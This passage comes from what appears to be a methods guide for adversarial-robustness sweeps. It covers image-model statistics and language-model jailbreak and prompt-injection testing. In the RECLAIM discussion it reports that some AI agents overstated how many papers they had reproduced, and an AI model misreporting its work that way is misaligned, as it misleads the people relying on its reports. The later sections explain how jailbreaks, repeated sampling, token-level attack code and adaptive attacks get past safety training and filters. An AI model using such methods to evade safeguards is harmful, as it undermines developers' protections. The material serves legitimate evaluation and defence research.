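  generated_images: none
model:
  weights_sha256: e07a...
  last_epoch_sha256: 77b2...
  chosen_by: PGD-40 on validation images, epoch 104 of 200
  normalisation: first layer of the model
training:
  code_commit: 3f9c2d1
  settings: trades-b6_cutmix.yaml   # includes weight decay, batch size
  seed: 2
attack:
  name: AutoAttack, standard version
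  code_commit: b81a6f0
  budget: linf, 8/255, pixels from 0 to 1
  seed: 0
defence: none
environment:
  container: sha256:5d20...
  gpu: A100, 40 GB
  driver: 570.86
results:
  clean_accuracy: 0.8461
  robust_accuracy: 0.5312
  per_input_file: outcomes.csv
  per_input_sha256: c3f8...
```

The code commits identify exact versions of the training and attack code. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording each tool's repository, commit or release, supported framework versions and software environment for robustness tests, because its name alone is not enough. The container hash covers most libraries, but the graphics driver usually belongs to the host machine, so it needs its own entry.

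If the sweep uses generated images, the record should also include the generator's name and training data. On Tiny ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reached 23.40% robust accuracy with images from a generator trained only on that dataset, and 31.30% with images from one trained on all of ImageNet. The more robust network was also trained on a larger share of generated images (80% rather than 60%), so the generator's data may explain only part of the difference.

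The per-input file has one row for each test image, with its true label, the model's predictions before and after the attack, and the size of the change to the image. Researchers can use it to combine attacks correctly and find changes that averages hide. For example, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the same images at the best and last checkpoints. The last checkpoint still had more than 95% clean accuracy on the images that had lost their robustness, so clean results would not have revealed the problem.

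These files are small. If each of the worked grid's 3,240 attack runs tests 10,000 images and each row takes 20 bytes, the whole grid needs about 650 megabytes. Saving every altered CIFAR-10 image at full precision would take about 400 gigabytes, so it makes sense to save them only for the most important cells.

Software should write the records, because people forget to fill in fields. Dioptra's snapshots cover much of the code and model history. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, presents deckard, a framework that runs experiments from settings the researcher specifies.

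### What happened when AI agents tried to reproduce papers

In 2026, several groups tested whether AI agents could reproduce published research, and their results give some evidence about what makes a paper easy to check. The most detailed study, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), covers 100 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers picked the experiment that supported its main claim with the least computing, then set a target result, a tolerance and a computing budget. Four agents attempted each paper once. Another language model graded the attempts from logs and output files, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders.

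| What the papers' authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money, so the strongest current agents would probably succeed more often. With one attempt per paper, small differences between agents mean little.

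Other projects found a similar gap between partial and full success. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best earned 59% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to check conference papers with coding agents and offered the first 750 participants $20 of computing credit each. Participants examined 2,226 papers, according to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of them and counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. With such small budgets, failure to confirm a claim is weak evidence that it is false.

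In *RECLAIM*, 58 of the 73 successful attempts ran the original main script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed attempts that could be classified. A sweep should therefore come with one command that runs any cell from its record. It should also include the trained weights, because retraining reintroduces the variation between seeds. In 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target number, and Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell how many of these misses came from agent errors rather than seeds or hardware. Publishing the spread across seeds would give anyone reproducing the sweep a tolerance for judging their result.

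Seven papers contradicted their released settings or model description. Generating the published tables directly from the cell records would prevent such contradictions. Researchers should also release the results as data files. When Snelleman and colleagues used a language model to extract the contents of 20 papers, about 70% of the numerical results were wrong or missing.

Not everyone has the compute to rerun a whole grid, so the release should identify one cell that takes little compute to run, and give its expected result and tolerance. In *RECLAIM*, only 1 of 48 attempts succeeded on the papers that needed the most compute, although the agents used 6% of the time available to them. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that those papers were also more complicated.

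*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses problems reported on GitHub as evidence of what stops people from reproducing results. Researchers can find many of these problems before release by asking an agent to run the low-compute cell on a different machine. Agents' attempts in *RECLAIM* cost about $12 each on average. Researchers should check the output files themselves, because those agents judged their own work badly. One claimed 43 successes where the grader found 10, and another claimed 19 where the grader found 27.

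## Analysing the results

A finished sweep is a table with one row per cell, and many of the differences between rows are noise. Some comes from the choice of test images and some from the random seeds used in training.

### Noise from the test images

The smallest test set in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* has 420 images, which gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points at 50% robust accuracy, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000. If two models are tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2.2 points (1.6 × √2), so a two-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is more robust.

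Testing both models on the same images can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose model A classifies 520 of 1,000 attacked images correctly and model B classifies 500. A alone is right on $b$ = 50 images, B alone is right on $c$ = 30, and on the other 920 they are both right or both wrong. Only the 80 disagreements affect the difference, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

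With $n$ = 1,000, this comes to 0.9 points, so A's lead is more than twice the standard error. McNemar's test makes the same comparison by computing the probability that a fair coin would split 80 disagreements at least as unevenly as 50 to 30, which is about 3%.

Pairing helps only if the models tend to fail on the same images. If A alone were right on 250 images and B alone on 230, A would still lead by two points, but the standard error would be 2.2 points again. The researcher needs the per-image results to determine which case applies, because the two accuracies aren't enough.

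### Noise from the seeds

A paired test compares two finished networks, so it doesn't show whether A's training method would beat B's if both were trained again. Suppose three runs of method A score 52.0%, 50.8% and 51.5%, and three runs of method B score 50.0%, 51.2% and 50.3%. A leads by 0.9 points on average, with a standard error of about 0.5. With so few runs, the lead has to exceed about 2.8 standard errors (1.4 points) to pass the usual 5% test, so these runs aren't enough to conclude that A is the better method.

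Pooling the per-image results from all three runs is a mistake, because the runs share the same 10,000 test images and each method still has only three trained networks. Pooling would give 30,000 results per method and make A's lead look significant.

Steadier training methods vary by about 0.3 points between seeds. For these, three runs per method are enough to detect a lead of about 0.7 points, and five runs are enough to detect a lead of about 0.4 points.

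### Interactions and analysis of variance

Suppose a small grid crosses two architectures with two losses and gives these average robust accuracies:

| | Adversarial training | TRADES | Gain from TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 40% | 48% | 8 points |
| Attention-based | 42% | 43% | 1 point |

The better architecture depends on the loss. The attention-based network leads by 2 points with adversarial training, and the convolutional one leads by 5 with TRADES. The size of the interaction is 7 points, which is how much more the convolutional network gains from switching to TRADES than the attention-based one does.

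Analysis of variance (ANOVA) splits the variation in a set of results into parts due to each factor, their interaction and noise. Suppose each of the four cells has three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The mean of all 12 runs is 43.25%. The TRADES runs average 45.5% and the others 41%, so each group is 2.25 points from the mean. Squaring 2.25 and multiplying by 12 runs gives 60.75, the sum of squares for the loss. The other rows follow in the same way:

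| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share of total | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 60.75 | 54% | 60.75 |
| Interaction | 36.75 | 33% | 36.75 |
| Architecture | 6.75 | 6% | 6.75 |
| Seeds (noise) | 8.00 | 7% | |

F measures the size of each effect relative to the noise. In this design, an F above about 5.3 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so all three effects are statistically significant. The architecture row reflects the convolutional network's average lead of 1.5 points, but that average would mislead anyone who plans to use adversarial training. When the interaction is large, it is better to compare individual cells. With only one run per cell, the researcher could not tell the interaction from noise.

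ANOVA assumes that the runs are independent, that the noise is equally large in every cell and that it roughly follows a normal distribution. Robustness sweeps can violate all three assumptions. Results for several inference defences on one trained network are not independent. Single-step training occasionally collapses, which makes some cells far noisier than others and splits their results into two clusters. Plotting every run usually reveals such problems.

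Welch's ANOVA does not assume that groups have equal variance. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the 1,440-configuration study, used it to conclude that TRADES helps convolutional and hybrid networks but not attention-based ones. Its follow-up comparisons used Tukey's test, which does assume equal variance.

A significant gain in one group and no significant gain in another doesn't show that the gains differ, because the second group may be noisier. Since the study trained every backbone with both losses, a more direct test would be to compute the gain for each backbone and compare the average gains of the architecture types.

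### Reducing many columns to one ranking

Rankings can also change with the attack budget, when two models' security evaluation curves cross. Suppose model A has 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 30% at 8/255, and model B has 55% and 35%. If accuracy falls linearly between the two budgets, the curves cross at 6/255. Both models average 45%, so the average would not show that A is more robust at 4/255 and B at 8/255.

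With more columns, a researcher usually needs a rule to produce a ranking. Let $a_{i,v}$ be the accuracy of model $i$ in column $v$, where a column is one test condition, such as one dataset under one attack. Four common rules are

$$\text{Sum}(i) = \sum_{v=1}^{V} a_{i,v} \qquad \text{Average}(i) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} a_{i,v}$$

$$\text{Worst}(i) = \min_{v}\, a_{i,v} \qquad \text{Borda}(i) = \sum_{v=1}^{V} \left(m_v - \text{rank}_v(i)\right)$$

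Here $V$ is the number of columns and $m_v$ is the number of ranks in column $v$. Without ties, a model's Borda score is the number of rivals it beats, added up over the columns. This table adds two columns and a third model, C:

| Model | Clean | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Sum | Average | Worst | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 62 | 60 | 30 | 234 | 58.5 | 30 | **5** |
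| B | 79 | 57 | 55 | 35 | 226 | 56.5 | **35** | 3 |
| C | 94 | 68 | 53 | 23 | **238** | **59.5** | 23 | 4 |

Model A gets 5 points, 2 for coming first at 4/255 and 1 each for coming second on clean images, under ℓ2 and at 8/255. Each model wins under at least one rule.

**Sums and averages** reward large margins in any column. They rank the models in the same order if every model has a result in every column, but a missing result counts as zero in a sum and is ignored in an average. C ranks first mainly because of its 12-point lead on clean images. Without the clean column, the sums are 152 for A, 147 for B and 144 for C, so C drops from first to last.

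Worst-case scoring ranks each model by its score in its weakest column. It suits a scenario in which the attacker can choose the attack, although taking the worst case for each image, as with an ensemble of attacks, is stricter. However, the hardest column can determine the whole ranking. If the researcher added a budget of 16/255 at which every model scored about 5%, noise might determine which model came first.

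The **Borda score** rewards models for ranking well in many columns and ignores the size of the margins. In the 1,440-configuration study, when researchers trained only the final layer, one EfficientNet-B0 ranked ninth of 80 by Borda score with an average accuracy of about 3%, while a Swin-B transformer with an average of 27% ranked eleventh. When most models score close to zero, differences of a fraction of a point can earn as many Borda points as large ones.

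A Borda ranking also depends on which other models are included. Suppose we add a model D that scores one point below C in every column of the table. The Borda scores become 7 for A, 5 for B, 8 for C and 4 for D. C overtakes A because C beats D in every column, although the results for A and C have not changed. Sweeps often contain near-copies like D, such as several versions of one backbone.

All these rules depend on the choice of columns. Three ℓ∞ budgets and one ℓ2 budget give the ℓ∞ norm three times the weight, and strongly correlated columns partly measure the same thing. Rank correlations between columns can reveal this overlap, but researchers should keep their signs. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* averages the absolute values of the correlations, so two exactly opposite rankings would count as perfect agreement. One group in its analysis contains only four configurations, so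 even unrelated columns would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.5.

The safest approach is to choose the rule when writing the scenario, then report whether the winner changes under the others.

### An early example with nine attack types

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is a leaderboard that ranks models by both average and worst-case results. It covers 16 defended CIFAR-10 models, each tested against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, for 2,880 evaluations in total. The types include attacks bounded by the usual norms, colour shifts, small movements of pixels, and elastic attacks, which warp the image.

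Raw accuracies are hard to average across such different attacks, because some attacks are much harder to resist than others. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a specialist, a small ResNet-18 trained against that attack alone. The competitiveness ratio (CR) is

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}(h) = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}\right] \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h) = 100 \times \min_{P} \frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

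Here $\text{acc}(h,P)$ is the accuracy of model $h$ under attack $P$, and $\text{acc}^*(P)$ is the specialist's. If a model scores 40% under one attack where the specialist scores 50%, and 10% under another where the specialist scores 40%, the ratios are 80 and 25, so the average CR is 52.5 and the worst-case CR is 25. A large model can score above 100 because the specialist is small.

The model with the best average CR, 67.76, was trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and extra data. The best worst-case CR was only 3.30, from a model trained on attacks limited by perceptual similarity. Since the specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, that model's accuracy under its worst attack was at most 3.3%, well below the 10% it would get by guessing. The top three models in the worst-case ranking came fourth to sixth in the average ranking and had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16.

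Conclusions about training also depended on the rule. In separate experiments, adding a million synthetic images raised the average CR but barely changed the worst-case CR. Training for more epochs raised the average and lowered the worst case, because the models became weaker against elastic attacks. A researcher who looked only at averages would recommend longer training and miss this weakness.

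Dai and colleagues also propose a stability constant, the largest change in a model's accuracy between two attacks of similar difficulty, divided by the difference in difficulty. This measure is less useful because the divisor can be tiny. If two attacks differ in difficulty by 0.01 points and the model's accuracy differs by 19 points, the constant is 1,900. The top model in the average ranking scored 1,901. Difficulty is based on the specialists' measured accuracy, so an error of a few hundredths of a point in that accuracy could change the constant severalfold.

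### Why the best cell looks better than it is

Luck tends to inflate the best score in a grid, just as it does the best of 20 settings during tuning, and the effect grows with the size of the grid. If measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 100 equally robust models will score about 1.25 points too high on average, and the best of 1,000 about 1.6 points too high. A paper that reports only its best cell will therefore tend to overstate the method's robustness, even if every measurement is sound.

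#### Testing the winner again

As with tuning, the most direct way to get an unbiased accuracy for the winning configuration is to choose it on one set of images and report its accuracy on another. Splitting 10,000 test images in half raises the standard error at 50% accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, a small loss of precision in exchange for removing the bias.

Testing the sweep's winner on new images doesn't correct for a lucky training seed. If the claim is about the training method, the researcher should also retrain the winning configuration with new seeds and report the average of those runs.

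Attacks can also overfit to the models they are tested on. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, warned that some attacks might already have overfitted to the few public models that researchers kept reusing. A sweep that tunes or selects attacks should set aside a few models for the final comparison.

#### Correcting for many comparisons

Crossing 4 architectures with 3 augmentations gives 12 combinations, or 66 pairs to compare. If all 12 were equally robust, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about three significant differences on average. Model A's two-point lead in the paired example had a 3% probability of arising by chance, but it would be weak evidence if it were the best of 66 such comparisons.

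The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first failure. If four comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125, so only the first passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three pass.

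Planning fewer comparisons also helps. Comparing each of the other 11 combinations with one baseline takes 11 tests instead of 66.

A correction for multiple tests should count every test the researcher ran, including those that found nothing. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports a p-value of 0.041 for changing the loss between pretraining and fine-tuning, from a test on the winners for each dataset. A second test, on average scores, gave 0.42. With two tests, the smaller p-value has to be below 0.025, so the result is not significant after correction.

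#### Publishing the whole grid

If the best cell in a sweep scores 57% and most others score 56%, almost any setting works, but if most score 45%, the user has to match the winning settings closely. Publishing every cell, including failed runs, lets readers see which case applies and use their own ranking rule. For example, someone who cares little about clean accuracy would choose A over C in the table above, but couldn't know this from a ranking by sums.

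### Survival analysis and cost

All the rankings so far use accuracy. In the thesis that introduced deckard, Meyers argues that sample size and cost make common robustness metrics poor indicators of real-world performance under attack.

Safety standards for machinery and vehicles may allow as little as one failure in a million, and ordinary test sets are too small to show that a model meets such a standard. A model that classified all 10,000 test images correctly could still fail on up to about 300 images in a million, at 95% confidence.

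The argument about cost is that accuracy ignores how long an attack takes. Meyers borrows a method from medicine and engineering, survival analysis, which models the time until a patient dies or a part breaks. Here the failure is a wrong answer, and the survival time is how long the attacker needs to cause it. An accelerated failure time model assumes that each factor stretches or shrinks this time:

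$$S(t \mid x) = S_0\!\left(\frac{t}{\exp(\theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_k x_k)}\right)$$

$S(t \mid x)$ is the share of inputs that survive beyond time $t$, $S_0$ is that share for a baseline model, and the $x$ values are factors such as the number of layers. A coefficient $\theta$ of 0.69 doubles the survival time for each one-unit increase in its factor, because $e^{0.69}$ is about 2. If half the inputs survive beyond one second at the baseline, half would survive beyond two seconds after a one-unit increase.

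One experiment fitted survival models to results from ResNets with 18 to 152 layers on three datasets, with four simple defences and six attacks. The best models put about 92% of pairs of survival times in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. But the models included the attack as a factor, and the six attacks run at very different speeds, so that factor may account for much of the accuracy.

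Deeper networks survived slightly longer, mainly because they take longer to process each query. This is weak protection, since an attacker with a copy of the model and a faster GPU could remove it.

Meyers then compares the defender's costs with the attacker's in the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic (TRASH):

$$\text{TRASH} = \frac{\text{training time per image}}{\text{expected survival time per image}}$$

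If training takes 0.1 seconds per image and an attack succeeds in 0.02 seconds, the score is 5. By this criterion, a score above 1 means the model is broken, because attacking it takes less computation than training it. Meyers contradicts himself on the main result. He writes in one passage that every ResNet configuration met the criterion, but in the conclusion that all of them failed it.

The score is also a flawed measure of robustness. Halving the number of training epochs halves the numerator, so a model can improve its score without becoming harder to fool. The score could still be useful for rejecting hopeless designs early, one of the uses Meyers proposes.

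Another experiment compared three types of GPU and found that networks trained on the L4, a chip sold for running trained models, survived about 20% longer than those trained on the V100. Meyers reports a cost saving of 75%, but the listed hourly prices of $0.81 for the L4 and $2.55 for the V100 give 68%. Higher clean accuracy was associated with shorter survival. However, the attack reduced accuracy to the level of guessing on all three datasets, so these results show how quickly vulnerable networks fail but provide little evidence about networks that resist attack.

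Both experiments also timed a whole batch of images and divided the time equally among them. Neither therefore recorded the failure times of individual images, which survival analysis is designed to use. All the attacks ran on standard benchmarks, so the thesis gives better evidence that clean accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness than that robust accuracy under a strong attack is a poor predictor of real failures.

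A sweep can use the method and avoid most of these problems by counting the attacker's passes through the model instead of seconds, which removes the effect of hardware speed. The attack code would need to record the pass at which the model first misclassifies each image. Images still classified correctly at the limit are "censored", meaning the researcher knows only that they lasted at least that long.

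Survival analysis can also use the size of the change in place of time. A security evaluation curve is a survival curve, because it shows the share of images the model still classifies correctly at each budget. Fitting an accelerated failure time model to the smallest successful change for each image would estimate how much each factor multiplies the change an attacker needs. A result such as "TRADES raises the required change by 20%" draws on every budget, so it doesn't depend on whether the researcher tested at 4/255 or 8/255.

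## Running the grid on language models and agents

A sweep on language models has the same structure as one on images, but almost every factor needs new levels. It also needs a person, a rule or another model to judge whether each attack succeeded, because a language model answers in free text, which can't be checked against a correct label the way an image classifier's answer can.

Researchers mostly test two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, usually by getting it to answer a harmful request. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user. Injections are most dangerous for agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as sending messages or making payments.

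| In an image sweep | In a language-model sweep |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Model, with its chat template and system prompt |
| Training augmentation | Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or ignore injected instructions |
| Inference defence | Filters on inputs and outputs, protective system prompts, limits on an agent's tools |
| Dataset | A set of harmful requests or agent tasks |
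| Attack | A jailbreak or prompt-injection method |
| Perturbation budget | A limit on attempts, queries or computation |
| Clean accuracy | Utility, meaning the quality of ordinary answers or the share of user tasks completed |
| Comparison with the correct label | A judge |

Perturbation budgets don't carry over to language models because an attacker can usually send any text. The closest substitute is a limit on the attacker's effort. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox for testing jailbreaks that records the queries, time and arithmetic operations each attack uses. The toolbox counts the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling answers to it, because some attacks need a lot of one and little of the other.

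Safety training is the hardest factor to vary on its own. Two downloaded models usually also differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of safety training. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) left training out of their grid because it typically requires access to the model's weights and a lot of compute. A researcher who wants to include safety training should train one base model in several ways.

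### Sets of requests and tasks

The benchmarks behind most current sweeps date from 2024. According to *Auto-ART*, HarmBench standardised jailbreak tests across 18 attack methods and 33 models, and JailbreakBench added 100 harmful requests and a growing public archive. The agent benchmark AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 injection tests. GPT-4o completed 69% of the user tasks without an attack and 45% under attack.

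Some sets of "harmful" requests contain many harmless ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten would have a 100% attack success rate on them, although it might have broken the policy only once.

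Agent benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, reached version 3.0 in July 2026 and version 4.0 in August. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts existing agent benchmarks into injection tests. Its software records an agent doing a task normally, finds text that an outsider could have written, and generates a goal for an attacker who controls that text.

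Text counts as an injection only if its goal exceeds what the text's owner may legitimately decide. A résumé containing an instruction to hire the applicant is an injection, but one that exaggerates the applicant's qualifications is only dishonest, because applicants may describe their own qualifications. Without this rule, a benchmark would penalise defences for letting through ordinary information that the agent needs.

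### Chat templates and faulty code

A chat template turns a conversation into one string of text and marks where each speaker's turn starts and ends. AdversariaLLM reports that some templates in common software differed from the model developers' own. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same test can give different results on different days. The record for each grid cell should therefore include the exact input the model received.

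Errors in attack code can be harder to see. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some attacks search over tokens. Suppose a request ends in "dog" and the attack adds a separate token "s". When someone types the result, the software may turn "dogs" into a single token, so the model never receives the input the attack tested. Earlier tools checked only the added text and missed mergers at its edges. AdversariaLLM checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 runs of the gradient-based attack GCG, the wider check removed 2% more candidates and affected 94% of the runs.

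Fixing this and other token errors raised attack success by up to 28% with the same model, requests and attack algorithm. An old attack with corrected code could therefore beat a new attack with faulty code. Generating answers in batches caused further errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the usual batch code reproduced the one-at-a-time answers 19% of the time, compared with 71% for AdversariaLLM's version.

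The toolbox includes 12 attacks and a baseline that sends requests unaltered. It works mainly with openly released models. It does not yet support add-on defences such as filters, so including them in a sweep requires extra code.

### How many attempts an attack gets

Language models usually choose each token at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same request may therefore get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If the chance of a harmful answer is 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one in 392 attempts is 98%.

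Unequal numbers of attempts have distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own method, which varies the sampling settings, and 31% for GCG. The study's method picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while GCG got only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 models, success with a single response stayed near 20% for almost every sampling setting. The rate rose, especially at high temperatures, when they counted a request as a success if any of 49 responses succeeded.

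Repeating a request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests unaltered to one Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got a harmful answer to 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, though a different judge scored the answers.

Luo and Han fixed the number of attempts for each group of attacks and included unaltered requests as a baseline. A request counts as jailbroken if any attempt succeeds. These are their baseline results, in per cent:

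| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 46 | 7 | 4 |
| 15 | 83 | 56 | 7 | 7 |
| 36 | 94 | 63 | 8 | 9 |
| 80 | 98 | 67 | 11 | 9 |

The number of attempts matters far more for Vicuna than for GPT-4o. A sweep can report success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, much as an image sweep reports accuracy at several budgets. Comparing attacks with a baseline of unaltered requests also reveals which attacks are useless. With five attempts, the three attacks that ask a model to play a persona all scored 0% on GPT-4o, while unaltered requests scored 7%.

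### The judge

A judge may be a list of keywords, a classifier trained on labelled answers, a general language model with written instructions, or a person. JudgeZoo, AdversariaLLM's companion package, provides 13 automatic judges from earlier work and warns users when their settings differ from the originals.

Judges make errors, and the errors don't cancel out. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate of single attempts, the expected measured rate is

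$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of failures that it flags. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on two models. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on model A's answers, and 0.90 and 0.30 on model B's. It is 80% accurate on both, but the measured attack success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B, so A looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on the two models' answers.

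If the researcher knows both error rates, the formula can be reversed:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives 50% for both models. The researcher needs the judge's error rates separately for each combination of model and attack, so people have to label a random sample of answers from each, including some that the judge did not flag.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the largest check of this kind among the studies here, with 6,642 human labels for answers from four models under five attacks. People judged 1,437 of the answers harmful, or 22%. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the four automated judges tested were right only slightly more than half the time. Combining judges did not fix this, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong label.

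A different automatic judge had already flagged every answer in the set, so obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, were missing. These figures therefore don't show that judges are no better than chance on ordinary answers. The result still matters for sweeps, because attack success rates are based on flagged answers. An attack that tries thousands of variations has thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. One such attack, Best-of-N, had the highest measured success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful.

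They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are harmful and the errors are independent, one flagged answer gives a 22% chance of a real success and ten give a 92% chance of at least one. Errors on the same request probably aren't independent, so the true gain is smaller.

People also need a definition of a successful attack. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A study of real-world danger might count only working instructions, which would give a lower success rate for the same answers.

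Agent tests can avoid much of this trouble by using fixed rules to judge success. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's rules check the state of the simulated environment after each run, for example whether a payment went to the attacker. Wang and colleagues also prefer such rules, but use a language model where a rule would miss something, such as a secret leaked in paraphrase. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for prompt-injection tests, uses a language model to judge attack success on all its datasets, so its success rates are not directly comparable with AgentDojo's.

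A sweep should save every answer, so that researchers can apply a better judge later without repeating the attacks.

### The inference backend

An inference backend is the software that runs a trained language model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five backends with a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library, using five open models and four benchmarks. Each model had the same weights, prompts and type of GPU on every backend, and random sampling was switched off.

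The largest difference was 16.6 percentage points, for a small DeepSeek reasoning model that scored 78.5% on a set of maths problems with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular backend. Across the 20 model-benchmark pairs, the median gap between the best and worst software was about 3.3 points. Model rankings mostly stayed the same because the models' scores were far apart, but two models with similar scores swapped places on a science test.

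Pape and colleagues traced the differences to two sources. Some backends process a model's scores with different default settings, which users can correct. Others use shortcuts for speed that slightly change the rounding. That can alter one token, and every later token depends on the ones before it.

Backends affect safety results too. On JailbreakBench, the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to attack varied by 8.9 points depending on the backend. A researcher who tested a defence on one backend and the undefended model on another could mistake a gap of that size for the defence's effect.

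*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) reports a full grid of 3 models, 5 backends, 6 benchmarks and 4 ways of generating text, or 360 cells. About 39% of the variation a user would see with default settings came from the backend. Random sampling and the backends' different default generation settings caused the rest. The paper recommends reporting the backend, its version and all generation settings. Pape and colleagues' survey of 35,000 publications found that few papers do.

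It is simplest to use one backend and version for the whole grid, then repeat a few cells on another. Researchers can't control the backend of a commercial model they access over the internet. Luo and Han point out that the provider may also add stricter filters to an account that keeps sending harmful requests. Running the cells in random order at least keeps such changes from affecting only one defence.

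### A grid of jailbreak defences

Luo and Han's grid covers 19 attacks and 15 defences. The defences can form 32,768 sets, so Luo and Han worked in stages. They chose five attacks that worked well on undefended models, dropped the defences that most damaged ordinary answers, and tested the rest separately and then together.

The defences work at three points. Input guards block suspicious requests, input modifiers change a request before the model reads it, and output guards block harmful answers. The best single input guard cut attack success by an average of 80%, and the best single modifier by only 18%. Luo and Han recommend a different combination for each of three priorities:

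| Priority | Combination | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Size of added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2 input guards, 1 modifier, 3 output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 s |
| Answer quality | 2 input guards, 2 output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Memory | 2 input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

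The security combination has 8 billion more parameters than the answer-quality combination and takes over 1.5 seconds longer, but it adds less than three points of protection. The cuts in attack success are relative, so a fall from 50% to 5% counts the same as a fall from 10% to 1%. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the three combinations cut attack success by 85% to 100%. They also blocked 1% to 8% of harmless requests that sound harmful.

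These results cover only attackers who have not adapted to the defences, because Luo and Han chose the attacks using undefended models. They acknowledge this limitation but argue that testing every attack on every defence would be too expensive. They also left out the strongest commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in pilot runs.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

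As with image defences, results against fixed attacks can be badly misleading. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues adapted existing attack methods to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

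Protective prompts, safety training and filters all failed against adaptive attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, was vulnerable to 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. Stacking several filters did not stop the attacks either, which is a reason to doubt that Luo and Han's combinations would withstand a determined attacker.

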